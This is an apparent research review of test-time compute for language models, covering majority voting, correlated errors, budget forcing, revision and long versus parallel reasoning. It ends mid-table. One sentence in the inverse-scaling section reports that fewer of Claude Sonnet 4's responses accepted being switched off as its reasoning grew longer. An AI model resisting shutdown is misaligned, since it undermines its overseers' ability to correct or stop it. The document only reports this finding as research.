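Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic argument for trusting a majority. If many jurors choose between two verdicts, and each is independently right with probability above 1/2, the majority is almost certainly right. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves this for classifiers. Copies of a language model are independent in a weaker sense, because their attempts at a given question are separate draws from the same distribution.

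Suppose a model gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right. If it has a 60% chance of being right on every attempt at each question, a majority vote over many attempts gets nearly all of them right. If it always answers the same 60% correctly and always misses the rest, the vote still scores 60%, however many attempts it includes. Real models lie somewhere between these cases. Single-attempt accuracy is the same in both, so finding where a model lies requires repeated attempts at the same questions.

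Using different models adds less variety than it would if their errors were independent. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that the wrong answers of different models are systematically related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. In one data set, a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, so the problem may persist as models improve.

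*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on a legal benchmark, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The 98.4% includes lucky guesses. The vote gave weak and strong models equal weight, so the result doesn't show that every way of combining the models would fail.

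Epoch AI saw the same overlap in mathematics. Across six groups of runs, models solved 165 of the 290 FrontierMath problems at least once, and they solved 140 of these in two or more groups. ChatGPT Agent was the exception, solving 14 problems that no other system had. It was the only one that could search the web, so its advantage probably came from access to new information.

Combining votes from models that make different mistakes can still improve accuracy. Suppose one model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and a wrong answer A 45% of the time, while a weaker model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and a different wrong answer B 50% of the time. Each model's own vote selects its wrong answer, but in an equal mixture the correct answer wins with 35% of the votes, against 25% for B and 22.5% for A. Komiyama and colleagues compute which mixture to use from questions with known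 answers. On a 2025 mathematics competition, two models that scored 90.0% and 73.0% when voting over very many samples reached 93.3% together. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain over the better model was one problem.

### Several rules on the same candidates

The most direct recent evidence on selection comes from SELF-POT, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026. Its 350 tasks include 60 in competition mathematics, 100 in programming, and 190 in which a model acts as an agent, with 160 of those in simulated apps and 30 at a computer's command line. Five low-cost models answered each task once and then with extra computation. The researchers counted every model call toward the computation used, including those that judged candidates, and graded the programs with hidden tests.

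In the main parallel method for programming and mathematics, a model wrote three candidates, then read all three and chose the best. Yang and colleagues also applied other selection rules to the saved programs, so that chance differences between samples would not affect the comparison of rules. The five models had 500 chances to submit a correct program.

| Selection rule | Correct | Change from one attempt |
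|---|---|---|
| None (one separate attempt) | 419 | – |
| Model judge | 376 | −8.6 points |
| Model judge, or the first non-empty program if judging fails | 437 | +3.6 points |
| Program that passes the most public examples | 453 | +6.8 points |
| Perfect choice (coverage) | 457 | +7.6 points |

Most of the apparent harm from extra computation came from judging calls that returned no usable choice, which left nothing to submit. GLM-5 wrote a correct program for 88 of the 100 tasks but submitted it for only 55. In 27 of the 33 lost cases, it selected no program. Falling back to the first available program recovered 61 submissions across the five models without extra computation.

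Choosing programs by the public examples, the sample inputs and outputs printed with each programming task, worked better than using the judge. In the 98 cases where the three candidates included both correct and incorrect programs, choosing by examples succeeded in 94 and the judge with a fallback in 78. Choosing by examples also cost 12% to 49% less, depending on the model, because it needed no judging call. With only three candidates, though, there were few chances for a wrong program to pass the examples. The results from Stroebl and colleagues suggest that wrong programs passing the tests become a bigger problem with hundreds of attempts.

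Mathematics problems have no such examples to test against, and the rules performed almost equally well on them. On 292 sets of three answers, the judge with a fallback was right 186 times and a majority vote 182 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The vote cost 12% to 21% less. Some failures in mathematics were errors of judgement. Qwen3-Next had a correct answer among its candidates on 38 of 60 problems but submitted a correct answer on only 30, and on the other eight it chose a wrong one.

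A single attempt by a better model can also be more accurate and cheaper than repeated sampling. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best of the five in mathematics, solved 52 of 60 problems with three candidates and a judge, at $0.176 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with a single attempt at $0.103. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, which is about half as high, sampling from Flash was cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.

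### Actions that allow no second attempt

All these methods depend on discarding failed attempts, which an agent can't simply do after it has sent a message or deleted a file. For the agent tasks, Yang and colleagues therefore had the models write several plans and choose one to carry out. On the app tasks, this lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points with the smaller budget and by 4.6 points with the larger. The result provides little evidence about the value of comparing plans, because the procedure often broke down before the agent took any action. MiniMax M2.5 failed at some stage of the procedure on 159 of 160 tasks.

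Agents can still use repeated sampling when they work on a disposable copy of their environment. The 250 attempts per bug on SWE-bench Lite were possible because each could start from the same unmodified code. Before acting in the outside world, a system can compare many proposals, but it usually observes the outcome of only the one it carries out.

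## What longer reasoning gains and where it stops

A single chain of thought can build on its own earlier results, which independent attempts can't do. Researchers use the term "sequential scaling" for three different practices that exploit this: training a model to write longer chains, using software to force a model to continue a chain it was about to end, and having a model reread and revise its finished answer. All three fit what Hariri and colleagues call single-trajectory scaling, because only one unfinished text exists at any time, but a finding about one often doesn't hold for the others.

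### Learned, forced and revised reasoning

Models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning. Given a question x, the model writes a chain z and an answer y, and training raises the expected reward R(x, y), which is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward by the answer and not the chain, so this objective doesn't directly favour length. Chains grow if those that check a step or abandon a bad approach lead to correct answers more often. The model also learns when to stop, because the marker that ends its reasoning is one of the tokens it generates.

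Forced continuation doesn't change the model's weights. Software removes the end marker and makes the model continue past the point where its training would have led it to answer. The text that follows may be unlike anything rewarded in training.

Revision starts a new call with the finished answer in the prompt. In self-refine, the model critiques its answer and then writes a new one based on the critique. The model often has no external feedback on whether the first answer was right.

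In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), forcing a model to restart its reasoning raised the average length from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, while accuracy fell steadily. In one example, the model had already solved the problem, and two forced restarts only led it back to the same solution. Models trained to reason in the ordinary way stopped improving near their training length, while models trained with a method called Delethink kept improving beyond it. So even when forced continuation fails, a model trained for longer reasoning might still improve.

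### Budget forcing in s1

The best-known experiment with forced continuation is in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025), which trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 questions, each with a chain of reasoning written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors, and only about 54% of the answers in the training set were correct. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) argues that so little training can't have taught the model to reason, and that it brought out an ability already in the weights.

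The researchers then controlled the chain's length with a technique they call budget forcing. To shorten a chain, the software inserts the end marker, so the model gives its best answer so far. To lengthen one, the software suppresses the end marker and appends the word "Wait". In their example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and moves to end its reasoning. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets 3.

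With this technique, accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 50.0% to 56.7%. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain was two problems, from 15 to 17. To see whether the appended word mattered, Muennighoff and colleagues suppressed the end marker twice and tried several alternatives:

| Text appended | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
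| No forced continuation | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions. With "Wait", the model solved one more AIME problem than with "Hmm". The clearest result is that it solved 14 fewer MATH-500 problems when the software appended nothing, which suggests that extra tokens help only if the text prompts the model to reconsider.

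Accuracy on AIME flattened out by the sixth suppression of the marker. Muennighoff and colleagues report that suppressing it too often can send the model into repetitive loops. The model can also run out of room for text. When they asked for up to 512 steps instead of suppressing the marker, its responses exceeded the maximum length on 12 of the 30 problems and accuracy dropped sharply. They suggested rotating the appended words, penalizing repetition, or trying suppression on a model trained with reinforcement learning.

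Later tests with smaller models found that accuracy can decline as well as plateau. Ghosal and colleagues applied the same technique to three models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other models and on two harder sets of mathematics problems. Other researchers have used training to control length. Ghosal and colleagues describe one such method, L1, which teaches a model to keep precisely to a requested length.

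### What revision gains and loses

Whenever a model reconsiders an answer, it can repair a wrong one or lose a right one. Let p be the accuracy before the revision, r the share of wrong answers that it repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

gain = (1 − p)r − pd.

Suppose that revision fixes a wrong answer 30% of the time (r) and spoils a right one 10% of the time (d). A weak model that starts at 40% accuracy fixes 18 answers per hundred questions and spoils 4, so it rises to 54%. A strong model that starts at 90% fixes 3 and spoils 9, so it falls to 84%. The strong model gets worse even though r is three times d, because it starts with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

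If both rates stay the same in every round, repeated revision brings the two models to the same accuracy:

| Rounds of revision | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 54.0% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 62.4% | 80.4% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| 10 | 74.8% | 75.1% |

The limit is r/(r + d), here 75%, whatever the starting accuracy. Real rates differ between models and change from round to round. For instance, the few errors a strong model makes are usually hard to repair, but it may also be less likely to abandon a right answer. An outside check is valuable because it can reduce d to zero. If a program can confirm that an answer is right, the system stops revising it, and further rounds can't lower accuracy.

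The formula also helps to assess a claim by Ghosal and colleagues that the early gains from "Wait" are mostly an illusion. They found that forced continuation scatters the model's answers: on GSM8K, the entropy of its final answers (a measure of how spread out they are) rose from 0.23 to 2.79. Their explanation uses a toy model in which answers lie on a line and follow a bell curve, and the reward is another bell curve whose centre is a distance D away. If V is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is proportional to

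e^(−D²/2V) / √V,

which is highest when V = D². Some scatter therefore helps when the typical answer misses the target, and more scatter hurts, even though the model never reasons any better.

This doesn't explain the GSM8K gain well. For accuracy to rise from 82.2% to 87.3%, the early continuations must have corrected at least 29% of the model's wrong answers and spoiled at most 15% of its right ones. Scatter that changed right and wrong answers at equal rates would have lowered accuracy, because most of the answers were already right. When accuracy later fell to 70.3%, the model lost at least 19% of the answers it had right at 1,100 tokens, and scatter is a plausible cause of that loss.

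### Tasks on which longer reasoning does worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning grows. The simplest task is to count someone's fruits when the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant probabilities or Python code. The answer is always 2. The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled set-up, they requested a certain amount of reasoning in the prompt. In the natural set-up, they had the model answer each question five times without instructions about length, then compared its shorter responses with its longer ones.

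| Task | Model and set-up | Shorter reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Claude Opus 4, both set-ups | Nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| Counting, with five such distractions | DeepSeek R1, natural | 70% | 30% |
| Counting, with irrelevant Python code | Claude Opus 4, controlled | Nearly 100% | About 80% |

In the reasoning chains the researchers read, the models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions. Familiar wording also misled them. One question mentions a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognized the birthday problem and tried to apply its solution. OpenAI's o3 did better on such questions when irrelevant material made the famous problem harder to recognize.

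Longer reasoning can also replace a good first guess with a worse one. When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades without examples, more reasoning led it to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor in the data, and more on sleep and stress. Adding a few examples with known grades to the prompt largely corrected this.

The effect isn't general. Accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks such as GSM8K, and o3 improved with more reasoning on the Python version of the counting task. Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they accepted being switched off. As reasoning got longer, the share of accepting responses fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the size of each effect may well have changed.

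Longer reasoning mostly makes little difference on questions of fact. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact that it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher settings with almost no change in accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2%. Two Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6% on one benchmark when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the smaller budget had often cut their reasoning short.

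### Length and difficulty

Long chains can look harmful merely because models write them for hard questions. Suppose a model answers easy questions in 1,000 tokens with 95% accuracy and hard ones in 10,000 tokens with 30% accuracy. Its long chains are wrong far more often, but shortening them might lower its accuracy on the hard questions even further. Length isn't a reliable measure of difficulty, though. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that the link between length and difficulty disappeared on problems with a different structure, and that a model often wrote very long chains for problems that needed almost no computation.

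The natural set-up of Gema and colleagues compares five responses to the same question, which removes differences between questions but still can't show that length causes errors. A response that starts with a mistake may run long because the model keeps trying to repair it, in which case the mistake causes both the length and the failure. Muennighoff and colleagues saw signs of this when they repeatedly sampled responses until one fell below a set length, and accuracy was higher with stricter limits. On one question they inspected, a response under the 4,000-token limit went straight to the right approach, while one under the 8,000-token limit backtracked a lot.

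Requesting different lengths gives better evidence about cause, although the request also changes the prompt. Results differed between the two set-ups on logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to match people with jobs, houses and so on. In the natural set-up, Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1 all did worse in their longer responses. In the controlled one, only R1 declined clearly. Opus 4 improved, declined and then recovered, and o3's results were noisy except on the largest puzzles, where it improved. Gema and colleagues conclude that models overthink more when they choose their own length, but much of the natural decline could instead come from responses that had already gone wrong. On the counting task, Opus 4 declined in both set-ups, which is stronger evidence that the extra reasoning itself harms performance.

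### Answers that stop changing

Revision can also stall because the model keeps returning to the same few answers. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues call such a set of answers an attractor in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (September 2026). Once the process enters the set, the chance of leaving it at the next step is below some small threshold, and nearby answers tend to lead into it. The paper studies successive complete answers, so its results apply to revision and not directly to a single unbroken chain of reasoning.

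The researchers tested self-refine and two other methods. One summarizes the previous answer before the model tries again. The other, recursive self-aggregation, keeps 12 answers at a time and has the model read a random selection of them before writing each new one. Across three models and three sets of math and game problems, an average of 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four rounds. The rate ranged from 23.3% to 88.7% and was highest for recursive self-aggregation.

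An attractor does no harm if its answers are correct. To estimate how many are harmful, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same question that had both ended in attractors. In 15.4% of pairs, one run's attractor contained only wrong answers and the other's did not. At least 7.7% of attractors were therefore wrong on questions that the same model could solve. Since 74.7% of runs ended in an attractor, they estimate that escaping the harmful ones could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points.

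To keep runs from getting stuck on an answer, Rance and colleagues choose the model for each call at random from a pool, because one model may not get stuck where another does. They combined GPT OSS 120B with two weaker models, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B. This lowered the share of runs that got stuck within four rounds by 21.2 points compared with GPT OSS alone. It also raised coverage by 3.3 points over the same number of independent attempts from the same pool. Two-thirds of those independent attempts came from the weaker models, which makes this baseline easier to beat, but they report similar gains over other baselines, including some matched by cost.

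Higher coverage didn't always produce better final answers, since switching models can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In the revision formula, mixing can raise both r and d. Recursive self-aggregation had higher final accuracy with GPT OSS alone than with simple mixtures of models. A schedule that balanced mixing with use of the strongest model beat GPT OSS alone by 2.2 points on olympiad mathematics and 2.3 on games. Rance and colleagues didn't test the method on frontier models.

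### Serial steps and repeated tries

A long chain of reasoning may be one long calculation or a series of separate attempts, like the fifty tests of candidate answers. Its token count therefore doesn't show how much serial computation the problem needed. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) measures this amount by circuit depth.

Suppose that one of ten approaches solves a problem, and that testing an approach takes 1,000 tokens. A chain that never repeats a failed approach needs 5.5 tries on average, while independent attempts that choose at random need ten. The chain saves almost half the total work, but only if it keeps a record of what has failed. Ten processors that each test a different approach would still finish sooner, after 1,000 tokens each instead of an average of 5,500 in sequence.

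The logic-grid puzzles allow a rough estimate of how much of a real chain is serial work. Gema and colleagues calculate that a puzzle with an 8 × 8 grid takes 64 deductions of about 100 tokens each, or 6,400 tokens without any backtracking. They allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, so in a chain that uses the whole allowance, more than half the tokens go to something other than the direct solution. Even the 6,400 tokens may overstate the serial work, because some deductions don't depend on others. The shortest chains they read went through the clues in order, while the longest contained many trial arrangements and repeated doubts about earlier deductions.

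Forcing a model to keep reasoning seems to add mostly repeated tries. On GSM8K, Ghosal and colleagues found that forcing the smallest model to write about 16,000 tokens in one chain lowered accuracy by 11.8 points compared with its normal reasoning. When they split the same budget among independent chains and took a majority vote, accuracy rose by 10.1 points. If the forced tokens had done necessary serial work, splitting the budget should have lost that work. But GSM8K's grade-school problems need few serial steps, and voting also helps by cancelling random errors, so this result can't show how much serial work a learned chain does on a hard problem.

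None of these experiments separates the two directly. A test could take long chains that ended in a correct answer, replace each abandoned attempt with a note of the approach that failed, and let the model continue from there. If accuracy stayed the same, the deleted attempts could have run in parallel. If it fell, the later steps must have used partial results from those attempts.

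## Long reasoning and parallel sampling compared at equal budgets

Researchers can compare long reasoning with parallel sampling without knowing how much of a chain is serial work. They give a model the same total budget for either one long chain or several shorter attempts, and count the correct answers in each case. Four studies from 2025 did roughly this and reached conflicting conclusions. A larger study from 2026 explains part of the conflict, because it ran the same models on very different tasks over a wide range of budgets.

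### What "equal" can mean

One chain of 40,000 tokens has the same total length as ten chains of 4,000, but the two options differ in the amount of computation and the waiting time.

| | One chain of 40,000 | Ten chains of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Pairs of tokens that attention compares | About 800 million | About 80 million |
| Forward passes in sequence | 40,000 | 4,000 |

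Comparing pairs of tokens is only part of a model's computation, but its share grows with the length of the text. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* that a long sequence therefore requires much more computation than parallel attempts with the same total number of tokens, and it also takes longer to generate.

The costs can differ even more when a model revises its work in separate calls, because providers usually charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. If the model makes six attempts in sequence and each call includes all the earlier attempts, it reads the first attempt five times, the second four times, and so on, for a total of 15 attempts read in addition to the six written. If the six calls are independent, the model rereads only the question.

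Two methods with the same token limit can also use different numbers of tokens. With a limit of 40,000, a single chain that stops early might use only 5,000, while ten parallel attempts may use nearly 40,000 in total.

Whether a comparison measures coverage or final accuracy matters as much as the budget. Measuring final accuracy requires a rule for choosing one answer from the attempts. If a model judges the attempts, a fair comparison would count the text it reads toward the budget.

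### Four studies from 2025

Comparisons of this kind predate most models that learn to write long chains of reasoning. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell and colleagues (2024) studied both parallel sampling and repeated revision. Later researchers reuse their revision procedure, either in one sequence or in several in parallel. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note that most of the evidence for the claim in Snell's title came before reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were widely available.

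Zeng and colleagues compared sequential revision with parallel sampling on 90 AIME problems, using QwQ, an early open reasoning model, and R1-Distill-32b, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For sequential revision, they removed the final answer from a finished solution, appended "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model rated more probable, and repeated this up to 40 times. For parallel sampling, they drew up to ten independent solutions. They plotted the results of both methods against the number of tokens generated.

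At the same number of tokens, parallel sampling raised coverage much more than revision did for both R1-Distill-32b and QwQ, even though a sequence of revisions counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. Revision made QwQ's final answers steadily less accurate, while R1-Distill-32b's improved up to about 10,000 tokens and then stopped improving. Revision had the advantage at the smallest budgets because a majority vote gains nothing from a second sample, but voting kept improving with larger budgets. In a separate test, majority voting raised R1-Distill-32b's score from 59.8% with two samples to 72.9% with 16.

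Forty revisions only roughly tripled the length of a solution, so each one added about a twentieth of the original length. The study therefore tested whether short revisions beat fresh attempts, which is a narrower question than whether long reasoning beats parallel sampling.

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, compared long and short attempts by the same 32-billion-parameter model. The model normally explores a problem at length before it writes out a solution. To make it skip the exploration, they started its response with a dummy exploration containing only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then went straight to a step-by-step solution.

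With about 700 tokens per attempt, the model solved 51.3% of the problems in AMC 2023, a high-school competition, without exploration and 28.9% with it. At this limit, the software often cut the exploration off and forced an answer, so the lower score mostly reflects unfinished reasoning. At around 3,500 tokens, the model did better with exploration when it had one attempt per problem, but skipping exploration gave higher coverage with two or more attempts.

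Much of that advantage disappeared when the system had to choose an answer:

| Competition and tokens per attempt | Coverage with exploration | Coverage without | Majority vote with exploration | Majority vote without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | 73.3% | 77.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 | 40.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

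On each AIME, the attempts without exploration gained only one problem under a majority vote. On AMC 2023, they did better with a vote weighted by the model's confidence, scoring 85.0% against 77.5%.

Ma and colleagues also compared the methods at equal waiting time, which allows many parallel attempts in the time of one. On olympiad mathematics, short attempts with a confidence-based choice scored 55.8%, while one unrestricted chain scored 54.1% and took nine times as long. The evidence that short attempts also used less total computation comes not from this result but from formal theorem proving, where a proof checker can pick out any correct attempt. Short attempts at proofs matched full-length ones with a quarter of the output tokens and a seventh of the waiting time. Short attempts did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Skipping the exploration hardly shortened the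 responses there, and the system couldn't take a vote on programs.

Wang and colleagues tested revision, best-of-n and several more elaborate methods on competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond, without a separately trained verifier. For two models trained on R1's output, nearly all these methods did worse than a majority vote. The results for revision are noisy because the researchers ran each sequence of revisions only once to save money, whereas they sampled up to 100 independent answers per question. The elaborate methods worked better with Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model, and sometimes beat voting.

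The wording of the prompts may have made revision look worse than it is. Before each revision, the prompt calls the previous answer "weak" and asks for every possible flaw, even when that answer is right. A model that acts on this description will probably change more of its right answers to wrong ones.

Another result in the study favours long reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B, sampled 256 times per question, used about ten times as much computation as a Llama model of the same size trained on R1's long chains, but was still less accurate. When the researchers cut the trained model's reasoning short, its accuracy fell, eventually to the level of Llama-3.3-70B. Long chains clearly helped the trained model, but the two models also have different weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

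*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) found, contrary to Zeng and Wang, that models usually did better when each attempt built on the earlier ones than when the attempts were independent. Sharma and Chopra gave five open models three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each, and used a vote to produce the final answer in both cases. Across three benchmarks, sequential attempts won in 43 of 45 configurations (95.6%), with one tie and one narrow loss. The largest difference was for six attempts by Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, where sequential attempts scored 76.7% and independent attempts 30.0%.

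The size of the advantage varied widely. The next table averages the sequence's lead, in percentage points, over three, six and nine attempts.

| Model | AIME 2024 and 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.4 | 12.4 |

The count of 43 wins is uncertain. For four AIME configurations, the sequence scores lower under every rule in the paper's comparison of voting rules than it does in the main results. Using those lower scores turns two of the 43 wins into ties.

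The limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt probably explains much of the advantage. Zeng and colleagues found that the models they tested lost a lot of accuracy on AIME if the limit was below about 16,000 tokens. An independent attempt that reaches the limit before finishing contributes little to a vote, but the next attempt in a sequence can continue from where the last one stopped, so six attempts in sequence work like one chain of up to 24,576 tokens. The limit would also explain why the leads were mostly small on GPQA Diamond, if its multiple-choice questions need fewer tokens. However, Sharma and Chopra didn't vary the limit, so their results don't test this explanation.

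### One agent run or ten

In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a much larger comparison. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, which came out between May 2025 and March 2026. They used five benchmarks:

- FrontierMath, for which they used 12 public problems
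- SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real software engineering tasks
- TerminalBench, which consists of tasks at a computer's command line
- Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields
- HealthBench Hard, a set of medical conversations that graders score against criteria written by physicians

The models worked as agents that could run programs and commands on the first three benchmarks, but had no tools on the last two. Each run, or trajectory, had a limit of 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and everything the model read counted toward it. When the working text exceeded 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary.

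A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half the runs, it was told after each submission whether the answer was correct, and a fully correct answer ended the run. In the other half, it received only an acknowledgement. A run also ended if a separate model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent.

Each model did ten runs of every task, five with feedback and five without. McFadyen and colleagues reused these runs to compare ways of dividing a budget. For a total budget B and k runs, they checked which runs had found a correct answer within B/k tokens, then calculated coverage. If B is 10 million tokens, a single run gets all 10 million, while ten runs get 1 million each. The table gives averages over the six models.

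| Benchmark | Total budget | Coverage, one run | Coverage, ten runs | Total budget at which ten overtake one | Tokens per run at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 | 2,300 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 | 22,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million | 0.5–1 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million | 0.9–1 million |
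| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million | 2.3–3 million |

At the full budget, ten runs had higher average coverage on every benchmark, but the gain was large only on the two benchmarks without tools. On FrontierMath, coverage rose from 62.5% to 65.3%, a difference of two out of 72 combinations of problem and model (12 problems and six models).

The HealthBench figures call for more caution. HealthBench scores answers on a scale, and the researchers counted a run as successful if its best score passed 0.38, the median over all runs, so about half of single runs succeed by definition. The grading model's scores also differed from those of two stronger graders, with a standard deviation of 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel because they are as often too low as too high. That is true of an average, but not when only one score in ten has to pass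 the threshold. Grading was much more reliable on Humanity's Last Exam, where the grading model wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect submissions in a check against stronger graders.

### When splitting begins to pay

Whether to split a budget depends on how quickly a run makes progress. For a given task, let F(b) be the probability that a run has found a correct answer after b tokens. One run with the whole budget B succeeds with probability F(B), while the coverage formula gives k independent runs a probability of

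1 − (1 − F(B/k))^k.

Suppose that a run has a 50% chance of success after 1 million tokens. Ten runs of 100,000 tokens are more likely to produce at least one success if each has a chance above 6.7%. If each has a 20% chance, at least one succeeds 89% of the time. If each has only a 2% chance, at least one succeeds 18% of the time, and the single long run is much better.

If every token had the same chance of completing a solution, one run and ten would succeed equally often on the same total budget. Splitting the budget works better when runs make most of their progress early and then get stuck. It works worse when each run must do a lot of preparation, such as reading a large body of code, or when later work builds on earlier discoveries. The budgets in the table fit this explanation. On FrontierMath, ten runs caught up with one long run only when each had about a million tokens, while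 on Humanity's Last Exam, 22,000 tokens per run were enough.

Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs on four of the benchmarks, and 65.5% on TerminalBench, ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens. At the largest budgets, the comparison therefore equalizes the tokens allowed more than the tokens used. A single run that stops early leaves the rest of its tokens unused, while ten runs get ten fresh starts. The budget at which ten runs overtake one is more informative than the scores at the full budget, especially on HealthBench, where single runs stopped improving within about 16,000 tokens.

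The study's method of counting tokens puts long runs at a disadvantage. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that agents on SWE-Bench Pro use about 473,000 tokens in 50 turns and 16 million in 250 turns. Five times as many turns take about 34 times as many tokens, probably because the model rereads a growing record at each turn. Ten short runs can therefore take more turns in total than one long run with the same budget. One long run still stayed ahead of multiple short runs on SWE-Bench Pro up to a budget of at least 23 million tokens.

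### Newer models gain less from splitting

On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from ten runs. The rank correlation between release date and gain ranged from −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro to −0.73 on TerminalBench. Six models form 15 pairs, and a correlation of −0.73 means the newer model gained less in 13 of them. A random ordering would give a correlation at least this negative about 3% of the time. The other four correlations are weaker, and all five come from the same six models, so the trend is suggestive but not well established.

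Newer models also solve more tasks in a single run, so they have less room to improve. This could explain why they gain less from parallel runs, but not why some lose coverage. With a total of 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all had lower coverage with ten runs than with one. Opus 4.6 also lost coverage on TerminalBench. Some problems apparently needed more than a million tokens in one run. Consistent with this, raising the limit for single runs on FrontierMath from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased coverage by an average of 11.7 percentage points, and the two oldest models levelled off earliest.

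With only 12 problems, one or two could account for these losses. McFadyen and colleagues also caution that the newer models may have seen some of the public FrontierMath problems in training. They used one simple agent design for every task, and a better design could change which method wins.

### Coverage and repeated submissions

The study reports only coverage for one run and ten runs, and doesn't measure how well a system would choose among the ten final answers. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget into ten runs added less than three points, so even a few wrong choices would make ten runs worse than one.

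A single run also counts as successful if any of its submissions is correct, including one that a real system might not submit, so one run is already a series of tries. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the model received feedback and by 9.3 points when it didn't. The comparison pools both kinds of run, so it mixes a system that has a perfect verifier with one that has none.

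To check whether this generous scoring affected their conclusions, McFadyen and colleagues also scored the runs without feedback by only the first or only the last submission. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, but the comparison of one run with ten came out the same. This check removes the choice among submissions within a run, but the choice among the ten runs remains.

### Why the results differ

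The studies tested different methods under the same two names:

| Study | Sequential or long method | Parallel or short method | What was equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Up to 40 brief continuations of a solution | Up to ten samples | Tokens generated | Parallel mostly ahead |
| Ma and colleagues | Attempts with a long exploration | Attempts without one | Tokens per attempt, or waiting time | Short attempts mostly ahead in coverage |
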